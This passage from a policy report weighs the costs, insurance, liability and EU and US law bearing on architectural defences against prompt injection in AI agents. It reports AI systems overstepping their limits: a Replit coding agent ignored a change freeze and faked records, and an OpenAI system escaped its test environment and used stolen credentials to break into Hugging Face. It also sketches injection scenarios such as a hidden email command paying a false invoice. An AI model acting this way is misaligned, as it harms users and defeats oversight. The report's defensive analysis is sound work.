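In the prompt injection sections of its card for Opus 5 and its later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes filters, a classifier for tool calls and tests with adaptive attackers. The future work it mentions there is similar. In its account of IH-Challenge, OpenAI treats the ranking of instructions as something to improve through well-designed training tasks. Neither company discusses source marking, attention restriction or separate parameters in these documents. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be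 completely solved, which suggests that the company did not expect a change of architecture to solve the problem at that time.

This is only weak evidence about what labs are doing, since a customer couldn't tell whether a model had a vector for each source added to its embeddings. A lab that found a real advantage would also have a commercial reason to keep it quiet, at least until competitors caught up.

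The industry has shown some signs of interest. Two Nvidia researchers designed source marking at every layer. One of SecPO's designers did the research at Google DeepMind and now works at Anthropic. The SecPO paper says its training method could strengthen architectural defences. None of this amounts to a plan by Anthropic or Google DeepMind to train a model with separate pathways.

The labs' own results give them reasons both to keep the current architecture and to change it. On the September version of the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5 percent for Fable 5 to 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1, with no announced change to the architecture. A lab that judges itself by that number has little reason to risk a new design. But Anthropic has said it will use the stronger version of Shade as its main coding benchmark, where it has much more room for improvement.

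## What losses, customers and insurers would pay for

The cheaper retrofits would cost a leading lab less than a day's sales, so the training cost alone is unlikely to decide whether it adopts one. The decision depends more on whether separation would raise or lower the model's sales. Customers say they worry about AI agents, and insurers are rewriting their policies to deal with them, but little of the published evidence is specifically about prompt injection.

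### A break-even rule

A lab gains from separation when:

added sales + avoided losses > training cost + lost sales

Added sales come from customers who would not otherwise have trusted the model with a task, and lost sales from customers who leave because the model has become worse at their work. Both should be counted after subtracting the cost of serving those customers. Avoided losses are what the lab itself would have paid because of hijacked agents, such as compensation. All three should be measured against a model that already has training like SecPO's.

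If the lab sells $50 billion a year, roughly the size of OpenAI or Anthropic in mid-2026, and keeps half of that after the cost of running its models, a 1 percent drop in sales would reduce revenue by $500 million and profit by $250 million. Retrofitting a model with attention restriction costs about $18 million in the middle estimate, so the lost profit would be about 14 times the cost of the retrofit. With three retrofits a year, it would still be more than four times the cost.

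The retrofit's cost is also low enough to recover easily. To earn back $18 million, the lab needs $36 million in extra sales, which is 0.07 percent of its annual total, or about six hours' worth. Separate encoders, at $290 million, would require a 1.2 percent increase in annual sales, and a design that needed a full extra training run would require about 10 percent.

These figures are net, so any sales lost to lower capability raise the target. Sales to customers whose agents have to follow instructions in outside text are most at risk. If customers could switch on the attention gates only where they wanted them, almost no sales would be lost. But if few customers used the switch, the gates would add few sales and prevent few losses.

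### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

Suppose an attacker writes to Maria in Tom's name, and a hidden command makes her assistant pay a false invoice. Her employer loses the money and may try to recover it from the company that sold the assistant, which may in turn blame the lab. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a possible dispute in which the business blames the system's developer, who replies that the customer configured the agent badly or gave it too much access.

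In several cases so far, the customer or the company running the application has borne the loss. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a tribunal made the airline pay. *AI Agents’ Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that when Meta's agent Muse gave a stranger the home address of a man selling a keyboard, Meta told the seller that this followed from permissions he had granted.

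Contracts tend to have the same effect. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to protect customers against some claims, mainly over intellectual property and the content of outputs. These promises are narrow because model providers will not accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build. The law may limit how far they can refuse it.

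The share of losses a lab bears can greatly affect its incentive to retrofit. If attention restriction prevented half of the losses from injection, a lab that bore every loss would recover the $18 million cost of the retrofit once losses reached $36 million a year. For a lab that bore only 5 percent, losses would have to reach $720 million a year. At that level, the retrofit would save $360 million a year, but $342 million of that would go to others.

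Labs that sell agents directly to the public have a stronger incentive, because no other company stands between them and the victim. The solar installer Wolf River Electric, for instance, is suing Google for at least $110 million, alleging that Google published false claims about it in AI search summaries.

A lab could also recover part of the saving by charging more for the safer model. A company that expects to lose $10,000 less a year should be willing to pay something extra for it. But the company has to know that the model is safer, and it can't see inside to check.

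### Losses on record

The largest loss connected to an AI tool in 2026 was the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
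2. In September, someone posing as a project director approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On October 20, the attackers used the infected computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

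By November 3, investigators and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. Binance has pledged to cover all customer losses.

Neither this account nor The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* describes a prompt injection. In the Post article, security executive Ori Segal lists the other steps, from the fake recruiter to an overly broad permission, and says that "none of it required a model". The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they could presumably give the AI tool orders as that employee. If they did, a source label would have marked their orders as trusted, and none of the four designs would have stopped them. They may instead have planted text for the tool to read, but until Binance confirms that, the theft should not count as a loss from prompt injection.

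Other well-known cases also turn out to be something else:

| Case | Reported harm | What happened | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | About $25 million | Criminals imitated executives on a video call, and an employee transferred the money | No, they deceived a person |
| Air Canada | Compensation to a customer | A chatbot invented a refund policy | No |
| Replit | A deleted production database | A coding agent ignored an order to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records | No |
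| McKinsey | Access to an internal AI platform | An autonomous agent exploited a flaw and could read and rewrite the database | Not described as one |
| Muse, September 2026 | A stranger at a seller's home at night | The agent agreed to a sale and gave out the address | No attack |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | No loss figure | Researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection work without any click by the victim | Yes, but a vulnerability rather than a known theft |

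The McKinsey and Replit cases come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents. The McKinsey intruder could rewrite the system prompts, which are trusted text. Source labels would not have helped, because they record where text came from, not whether someone has tampered with it at the source.

The Muse case is closer to the problem that separation addresses, because the agent gave out the address when an outside message asked for it. But the message came from a buyer, not an attacker, and the seller had asked Muse to handle the sale, which normally involves telling the buyer where to collect the item. A model that ignored every request from buyers could not have sold the keyboard, so Muse needed a rule about which details to share and when to ask the seller first.

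None of these cases is a confirmed injection with a published cost, but this is weak evidence that such losses are small. A company that finds an unauthorised payment may record it as ordinary fraud. The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, points out that agents leave a thin audit trail and do not always behave the same way twice, so it can be hard to work out afterwards why an agent acted as it did. Surveys of insurers don't settle the question either. Rosanes cites one by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI, a category that includes everything in the table.

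A lab can therefore document almost no avoided losses today to count in the break-even rule. It would have to justify the retrofit by the attacks it expects later or by added sales.

### What buyers say and what they do

About 60 percent of business leaders in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of "concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". In another survey, 87 percent of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The first figure matters more here because it reflects delayed purchases. But errors and malfunctions include invented facts and deleted databases, which separating instructions from data would not prevent. Company spending on frontier AI also grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, so these worries have not stopped most buyers.

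Banks have made the most specific complaints about agents that spend money. In September 2026, a group including NatWest, Bank of America, ING and Capital One warned that shopping agents were advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. *Banks Warn AI Shopping Bots Raise Scam, Fraud and Data-Privacy Risks* (Howcroft, 2026) reports that consumers told the banks they feared an agent might buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to fraud, and that they did not know who would help them if it did. The banks also worried about agents that type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

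An injected command on a fake shop's page could cause several of these harms. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers* reports a related warning that someone could manipulate an agent into buying from a fake merchant. But the banks' proposals cover disclosure, transparency, data protection and freedom of choice. Under them, shops would learn when they were dealing with an agent, but the agent's model would not have to resist attack. The banks describe customers as enthusiastic. At the British retailer John Lewis, the share of searches from AI agents rose from 0.3 to 2.5 percent in a year.

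It is harder to tell whether buyers choose a model because it resists prompt injection. Anthropic publishes its results beside its competitors', which suggests it expects some customers to compare them. But companies also consider price, speed and ability, and published scores don't show how much security affected their choice.

Buyers say they would pay for insurance that compensates them after AI failures. In a report by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, more than 90 percent of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. These are only stated intentions, and the extra premium would cover every kind of AI failure, but they still allow a rough estimate of what a safer model might be worth to a customer.

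Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for insurance and $1 million for AI models. An extra 10 percent on its premium would be $10,000, or 1 percent of its spending on models. Suppose also that such companies account for $10 billion of the lab's sales, a fifth of the total. If they all paid the lab that 1 percent for complete protection, it would collect $100 million a year. But if injection made up a tenth of the risk and the new design prevented half of that tenth, the fair price would be only $5 million, less than the cost of the retrofit.

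Winning over hesitant customers would be worth more. Suppose companies are holding back $1 billion of purchases from the lab because they don't trust its agents with outside text, and they go ahead with 5 percent of it because of separation. The lab would gain $50 million in sales and $25 million in profit, enough to cover the retrofit. Losing half a percent of its existing $10 billion in sales to similar customers would cancel that gain. A lab knows more about both numbers than any outsider, because its sales staff hear why customers hesitate.

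### How ordinary policies treat an agent's actions

Customers would have a financial reason to ask labs for separated models if insurers charged less to cover agents that use them, or refused to cover agents that don't.

Trout and colleagues estimate that as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was under "silent" policies, which neither include nor exclude the risk and are not priced for it. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells specialist cover and so benefits if ordinary policies look inadequate. The co-authors include people from large insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

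Cyber insurance is the most likely source of payment for losses from a prompt injection. It covers costs such as business interruption, system recovery, investigations and legal fees. But most policies are written for a particular security event, such as an employee stealing data or an intruder disabling a server. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that an agent can cause a loss without such an event, by misusing access that its owner deliberately gave it.

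Insurance may not cover a loss like the one from Maria's false invoice. The attacker never stole a password or entered the company's network. He sent an email, and an assistant with permission to make payments made a payment. Leung and colleagues point out that an insurer would have to decide whether injecting a command into a model counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". A policy on crime or social engineering may not cover the loss either, since it is often written for cases where a criminal deceived a person.

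For now, most cyber insurers seem to be clarifying their policy wording instead of refusing to pay. QBE told Reuters that losses remain covered if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said that customers want AI risks inside their broad cyber policies. Some executives described discussions of narrower exclusions, one for losses that a single model causes at many companies at once and another for expensive decisions made by an agent working as designed.

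Liability insurers have gone further. Verisk writes standard policy language that many American insurers use, and since January 2026 one of its forms has let them write general liability policies that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. The broker Willis found that within a year, professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either explicitly covering it or completely excluding it.

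Excluding AI losses from insurance policies can raise demand for safer models, because a company that can't insure a loss has more reason to prevent it. But an insurer that has excluded those losses has nothing to gain from asking which model a customer uses.

### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

There is now a small market for AI-specific insurance. Leung and colleagues used insurers' public statements to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Four products, from Armilla, Testudo, AIUC and Munich Re (aiSure), appeared to cover both direct and indirect prompt injection. The researchers counted a risk as covered if the marketing named it or was worded broadly enough to include it, so the contracts may cover less.

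Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. These amounts are useful to a company with one faulty agent, but small compared with the losses that a single flaw in a widely used model could cause.

AIUC comes closest to making security a condition of cover. It launched in July 2025 with a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification (Fortune, 2025), and it ties its liability cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard for agents. An insurer can use such an audit to test for prompt injection and refuse customers who fail.

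That still falls well short of paying for a particular defence. Leung and colleagues discuss what the software developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: an agent that can read private data, receives untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Any agent with all three is open to data theft by injection. No public product in their survey appeared to be priced according to whether a customer's agents had this combination. If insurers don't yet charge for the most obvious risk factor, they are unlikely to charge for differences in how a model computes attention.

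Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers start adjusting prices for a system's safeguards and using test scores in place of missing claims data. A score for resistance to prompt injection would fit this plan, and a lab with a separated model would benefit if its model scored better.

### What happened with multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurers have pushed a technical defence into wide use before. Around 2020 and 2021, after ransomware claims rose sharply, many began to require multi-factor authentication before they would sell or renew a policy. Login then needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough.

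There was good evidence that multi-factor authentication worked. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) estimated that it cut the risk of a compromised business account by 99.2 percent, and by 98.6 percent when the password had already leaked. Insurers also enforced the requirement. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of a manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. This evidence does not show how many companies would have adopted multi-factor authentication if insurers had not required it.

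The requirement probably mattered more than any discount could have. The company that pays $100,000 for insurance and $1 million for models would save $5,000 from a 5 percent discount for using a separated model, but it would lose $10,000 if that model did 1 percent less useful work. The risk of losing its insurance would be a far stronger reason to switch.

Attention gates share some of the features that made multi-factor authentication easy to demand, but not the most important ones:

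| | Multi-factor authentication | Source labels with attention gates |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The insured company | The lab first, then the company, which must label its text |
| What an insurer can check | Which accounts need a second step | Whether the gates are on and which sources count as untrusted |
| Evidence of effect | About 99 percent fewer compromised accounts in real use | Large reductions in laboratory tests, depending on the attacker |
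| Loss data | Many ransomware claims | No published claims |
| Availability | Many suppliers | No announced frontier model |

The situation in the last row creates a deadlock. An insurer cannot require something its customers can't buy, and a lab has less reason to offer it while no insurer asks for it. A bank large enough to negotiate directly with a lab could break the deadlock without an insurer.

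Electrical safety testing is an older example that fits better in one respect, because a householder did not have to understand the wiring inside a lamp, just as Maria's employer should not have to understand attention. Trout and colleagues recall that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. It tested products, a building's insurance came to depend on its mark, and governments later wrote the standards into law. Unlike a language model, though, a lamp that passed its test did not face attackers looking for new ways to make it fail.

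### Why insurers need tests and loss data

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often losses will happen and how large they will be, then adding its expenses and a margin. Suppose 2 percent of companies with AI agents suffer a loss from prompt injection each year, and the average loss is $1 million. The expected cost is $20,000 per company per year. If a separated model halved the frequency, the insurer could charge $10,000 less.

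The insurer would first have to find out that the frequency had halved. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 percent, it would need to observe about 2,300 customers with the separated model and another 2,300 without it for a year. By then, most of them would have moved to a newer model. Trout and colleagues point out that claims data on AI in general goes out of date quickly, since the length of task that agents can complete is doubling about every four months.

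No such data is public. Leung and colleagues found no published claims records for any of the specialist products, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling theirs for less than two years. In a companion study, some of the same researchers compared the 55 threats with 3,054 AI incidents reported from 2024 to 2026. The number of products covering a threat was barely related to how often it occurred. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident.

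Test scores, the obvious substitute, don't translate easily into a yearly risk. Claude Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all the attacks in a fixed benchmark, but an attacker that had practised succeeded in almost every scenario. An insurer would have to know which test is closer to the attacks its customers will face, and how many criminals will try. A test can still show which of two models is harder to attack, provided the same attacker gets the same amount of practice on each. That would be enough to justify a discount, but not to set the whole premium.

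An insurer could easily verify that an application uses a separated architecture, since a lab could certify that the model has the gates and the application's settings would show that they are on. These checks would reveal little about how well the gates work. The GPT-OSS-20B gates were much weaker when the model reasoned less before answering, so two customers with the same gates could face quite different risks. A strict limit on what can pass from outside text to the rest of the system is easier to insure, because its guarantee does not depend on the attacker's skill.

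Source labels might help more after a loss than before it. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (June 2026) says that to transfer an AI loss to an insurer, a company must connect what the system had permission to do, what it actually did, and a loss that the policy covers. If any of the three is missing, the company bears the loss. For Maria's false invoice, a log with source labels would show that the payment request came from an email and not from her. The log would not prove that the email caused the payment, but it would give an investigator a much better starting point than a single stream of text. An ordinary application could keep the same log without changing its model, so this is an argument for labels more than for a new architecture.

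Shared models also make losses harder to insure. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the few who suffer large losses. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments. An attacker who found a way around the gates in one popular model could use it against thousands of insured companies on the same day. Better resistance would make this less likely, but it would not make the losses independent. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures at a model provider. If an insurer did so and treated a bypass of the gates as such a failure, it would have little reason to reward customers for choosing the safer model.

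Insurers can also ask for a cheaper control. Leung and colleagues argue that the first response to the lethal trifecta should be to remove one of its three parts. An insurer can check from a list of permissions whether an agent that reads outside text can also send messages or make payments, and it doesn't need to understand how the model works to see why that matters. Pressure from insurers may therefore lead to agents with fewer tools before it leads to different models.

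Some customers cannot accept that solution. Maria's assistant is useful because it reads her private email, including messages from strangers, and replies for her. To reduce the risk from agents like this one, an insurer would have to ask about the model and the software around it.

A lab confident in its design could guarantee such customers that injections would succeed no more than a stated share of the time in an agreed test, and compensate them if the model did worse. Munich Re has sold a similar arrangement, aiSure, since 2018. It backs a company's promise to its customers that a model will perform to an agreed standard. With a guarantee against injections, the lab would bear more of the cost of a weak model, and the premium for backing the guarantee would show what a more resistant model was worth.

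## What laws, regulators and courts require

No law in the EU, the UK or the US appears to require a language model to keep instructions and data apart. Three EU laws come closest. They require secure products, or make manufacturers pay for the harm that defective ones cause, but leave the choice of design to the manufacturer. The other texts in this table are voluntary:

| Rule or guidance | Does it cover prompt injection? | Result or design? | When does it apply? |
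|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, in high-risk systems, but not by name | Result | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Draft European standard prEN 18282 | Yes, by name | Risk assessment, measures and tests | Publication planned for January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Probably, in software that users install | Result, but may force a change of design | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 |
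| EU Product Liability Directive | Only for some kinds of harm | Result | Products marketed after December 8, 2026 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre guidance | Yes, by name | Design of the software around the model | Published December 2025 |
| US work at NIST | Yes, by name | Mainly tests | No binding date |

### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must withstand people who exploit a weakness to change, without authorisation, what the system does or how well it works. The paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection, but it seems to cover a recruiter's tool that reads a CV with a hidden instruction, because the candidate is allowed to submit a CV but not to direct the scoring. Maria's email assistant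 is probably not high-risk, so the duty would not protect her.

The security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a company could rely on training, filters, restricted permissions or a separated model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

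The duty was supposed to start in August 2026. Because the technical standards were late, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly.

That exception could discourage companies from retrofitting old systems. If a company added attention gates to an old hiring tool in 2028, a regulator might treat this as a significant change, and the company would then have to meet all the rules for high-risk systems. This should matter less to companies that replace their models often, since a new model may count as a significant change anyway.

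Article 15 also puts the duty on the company that sells the hiring tool, which may be renting its model from a lab. Labs have their own duties for general-purpose models. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that these duties have applied since August 2025 and that the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. For the most capable models, the duties include adequate cybersecurity, but again they don't require a particular architecture.

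### The draft standard

Companies usually show that they comply with EU product law by following a harmonised standard. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Companies can also comply in other ways.

For Article 15(5), that standard is likely to be prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the May 2026 draft from the European standards bodies, defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds instructions in data an AI system later processes. It also defines a "model flaw" as an exploited weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. Insufficient constraints on the model's behaviour can cause one. An assessor could argue that reading Maria's request and Tom's email as one stream fits this definition, which would bring architecture within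 the standard's scope.

If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft allows companies to use another measure and justify it in their documentation. It also acknowledges that nobody can eliminate every risk. To justify omitting source labels, a lab could point out that no frontier model has them built in and that trained models already resist most attacks.

The draft has clauses on adversarial testing, how much the attacker should know about the system, and acceptance criteria. If the final standard required a low success rate for attackers who practise on the target system, that could push developers to change their architecture more than any clause about architecture would.

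Public comments on one draft standard closed on July 15, 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. A separate baseline standard, ETSI EN 304 223, is already available. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that the ETSI standard treats indirect prompt injection as a threat that needs AI-specific defences.

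### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security requirements for software and connected devices, whether or not they use AI. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the official guidance, the Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software they only access remotely.

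If Maria opens her assistant in a browser, the Act probably doesn't apply. If she installs it as an app, the Act covers the app and any remote processing it needs that its maker developed or is responsible for. A lab that offers its own app would therefore have to consider the model behind it. It is less clear whether a small company whose app uses a rented model would have to do the same.

Annex I, as reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, requires a product to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", protect data and commands from manipulation that the user did not authorise, and limit the damage an incident can do. A lawyer could argue that a command in Tom's email adds to Maria's orders instead of manipulating them, but the general duty to provide an appropriate level of security would still apply.

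The ban on known vulnerabilities applies on the basis of a risk assessment, and the European Commission's guidance of July 2026 accepts that some risk will remain. Without that allowance, the ban would keep every agent that reads outside text off the market, because prompt injection is well known and no model resists it completely. The manufacturer must still reduce the risk to a level set by the law, and it cannot use its costs or commercial strategy to justify a higher one. If the available measures are not enough, it may have to change the product's design, functionality or intended purpose.

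This is the clearest official statement that an insecure design may have to change. It is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026). The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. For a lab with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.25 billion, about 70 times the estimated cost of retrofitting attention restriction.

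The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) classes browsers as important products, so a browser with a built-in agent would need a more demanding assessment than an email app. A high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity duty (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Under the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment for such a system should consider attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour.

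The reporting duty has already started. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, even if the product was on sale before the Act. These reports could begin to fill the gap in loss data that makes injection hard to insure, but only if those bodies publish what they learn.

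### When a safer design makes a product defective

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people for certain harm caused by a defect. The claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or the destruction or corruption of personal data. Maria could claim if a command on a web page made the assistant delete her family photos. But the directive leaves out much of what injection attackers want. Maria's employer could not use it to recover the money if a hidden command made the assistant pay a false invoice, and a leaked email would not count as destroyed or corrupted data.

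Maria would have to show that her assistant lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the directive, the assistant would not be defective merely because a rival already sold one with attention gates that would have stopped the attack. But she could still use the rival's product as evidence that the risk was avoidable, alongside her assistant's design, its foreseeable use and the relevant cybersecurity rules.

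Several provisions would strengthen her case:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the lab to disclose evidence, such as internal tests of a separated model. If the lab refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help her win.
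- If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, showing that one is likely can be enough.
- The lab cannot reduce its liability because an attacker also contributed, or exclude it in its terms of service.

The lab could rebut these presumptions. It could also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, but this would be difficult because the attack was named in 2022. If another company built the assistant, the lab might show that the fault lay in how that company used the model. For example, the company might have labelled a web page as trusted.

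Having to disclose test results could discourage labs from testing separated models, since a lab that never runs the tests has no unfavourable results to hand over. But avoiding the tests would offer little protection, because published experiments already show that such designs exist.

A lab that hosts a model can update it at any time, so a court may judge the model by the safety people could expect when the harm occurred. If separating instructions from data became common, a court could find an older model without it defective, even though the model's design had not changed. While separation remains a research technique, a court is more likely to consider whether the lab used the best available training and required confirmation before irreversible actions.

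### American courts and duties of care

In many American states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A known and affordable alternative therefore matters more directly in these states than under the EU directive, though states differ on the test and on whether software counts as a product.

Suppose injections cost a lab's users $200 million a year, and attention gates would prevent $100 million of that. Three retrofits a year would cost the lab about $54 million, so the gates would look like a reasonable precaution. If they also made a $50 billion service 1 percent less useful, users would lose about $500 million in value, and the gates would look unreasonable. The claimant would do better to argue that the lab should have offered the gates as an option for applications that only read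 outside text, which would avoid most of the loss in usefulness.

The lab could reply that better training, like SecPO's, would have prevented the same harm for less money. This might not win the case, because the claimant could then ask why the lab hadn't used that training. But the argument shows that product liability gives labs a reason to choose the cheapest adequate defence, which may not be a new architecture.

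No known American judgment settles who is liable for harm caused by a prompt injection. The closest disputes concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems during testing. *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who expects courts to ask what developers knew and what guardrails they had. He compares a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked.

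In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Tucker, the system broke in to get information it needed for a task, so this was not a prompt injection. Some legal experts think a criminal case would be very hard to bring, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks. A negligence claim would not depend on such intent. If a court found that a developer owes a duty of care to outsiders whom its agents may foreseeably harm, victims of prompt injection could cite the ruling. Labs would find it hard to call these attacks unforeseeable, because they publish how often the attacks succeed against their own models.

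The federal testing framework could influence what counts as reasonable care. A June 2026 executive order invites labs to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. If most labs take part, a court might consider a lab careless for refusing or for ignoring a warning from the testers. The administration has not released details of the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tests for prompt injection.

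In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which deals with prompt injection. In tests on an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the strongest new one 81 percent. In January 2026 the institute, by then renamed, asked the public how to secure agents and gave indirect prompt injection as an example of the risks. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but courts can use it as evidence of what a careful developer should know.

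### British guidance and financial regulators

The National Cyber Security Centre's guidance has no legal force either, and it concentrates on the system around the model. David C doubts that anyone can fix prompt injection the way prepared statements fixed SQL injection, so he recommends fixed safeguards that don't depend on a language model. He likes a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. After reading Tom's email, an assistant could then do nothing with Maria's account, because Tom has no access to it.

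The post also tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. In a lawsuit, a lab could cite the post to show that no complete defense existed, and a victim could cite it to show that the lab knew this and still gave the assistant access to a bank account.

Financial regulators have more power over banks than over labs. Seers (2026), in *Financial Services’ AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator’s Review*, reports that a July 2026 review recommended that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority consider within three to six months whether its remit should extend to AI models it does not already cover. The review's main concerns were chatbots that give financial advice and companies' dependence on a few providers. The authority does not have to follow the review's recommendations.

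The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks since January 2025 to manage and test their technology risks, including those from suppliers. A bank could cite the Act to demand source labels or prompt-injection tests in its contract with a lab, although the Act does not require a particular model design.

### Should the law require separation or test results?

A stricter law could require a design, such as source labels that affect the model's computation, or a result, such as a limit on how often attacks succeed.

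The technical case for a design rule comes from researchers such as Pant and colleagues, who conclude that a shared pipeline cannot offer perfect protection, and from Red Hat, which wants applications to declare which text is data. David C also favours protection by design, but outside the model. All of them are advising engineers, and a legal mandate would go further. The best argument for a mandate is that a regulator can check whether a design is present without predicting who will attack, whereas test scores depend on the attacker. A mandate would also lead labs to sell such models, which insurers cannot require while no lab sells one.

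EU legislators have mostly required results rather than specific designs, and the draft standard likewise allows alternative measures. Trout and colleagues similarly recommend pricing insurance by test scores. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and reject separating instructions from data as a goal, because agents often need to act on what outsiders tell them.

The experiments support regulating a model's results rather than its design. A law that required source marking would accept ISE, which barely reduced attacks in one test, and an ASIDE retrofit that left an agent unable to complete most of its tasks. It might also reject a model trained with SecPO that resisted attacks better than either. Regulators should instead require tests of how well a model resists attackers who adapt to it and how much legitimate work it still completes.

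A narrow design rule requiring applications to record where each passage came from and pass that record to the model provider would still make sense. The records would help with investigations, permission checks and separated models, and the rule wouldn't commit anyone to an architecture that might fail.

Of existing rules, the Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to forcing a change of architecture. It applies to ordinary installed software, makes no exception for cost, and can require a new design when other measures fall short. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to few assistants that read email, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover most stolen money. Even under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer would probably start with cheaper changes. It could make the assistant ask the user before sending anything, remove its access to payments, or offer it only through a browser,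 where the Act may not apply. A regulator would have to find all of these inadequate before the manufacturer had to change the model itself.

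## How long comparable security changes took, and published forecasts

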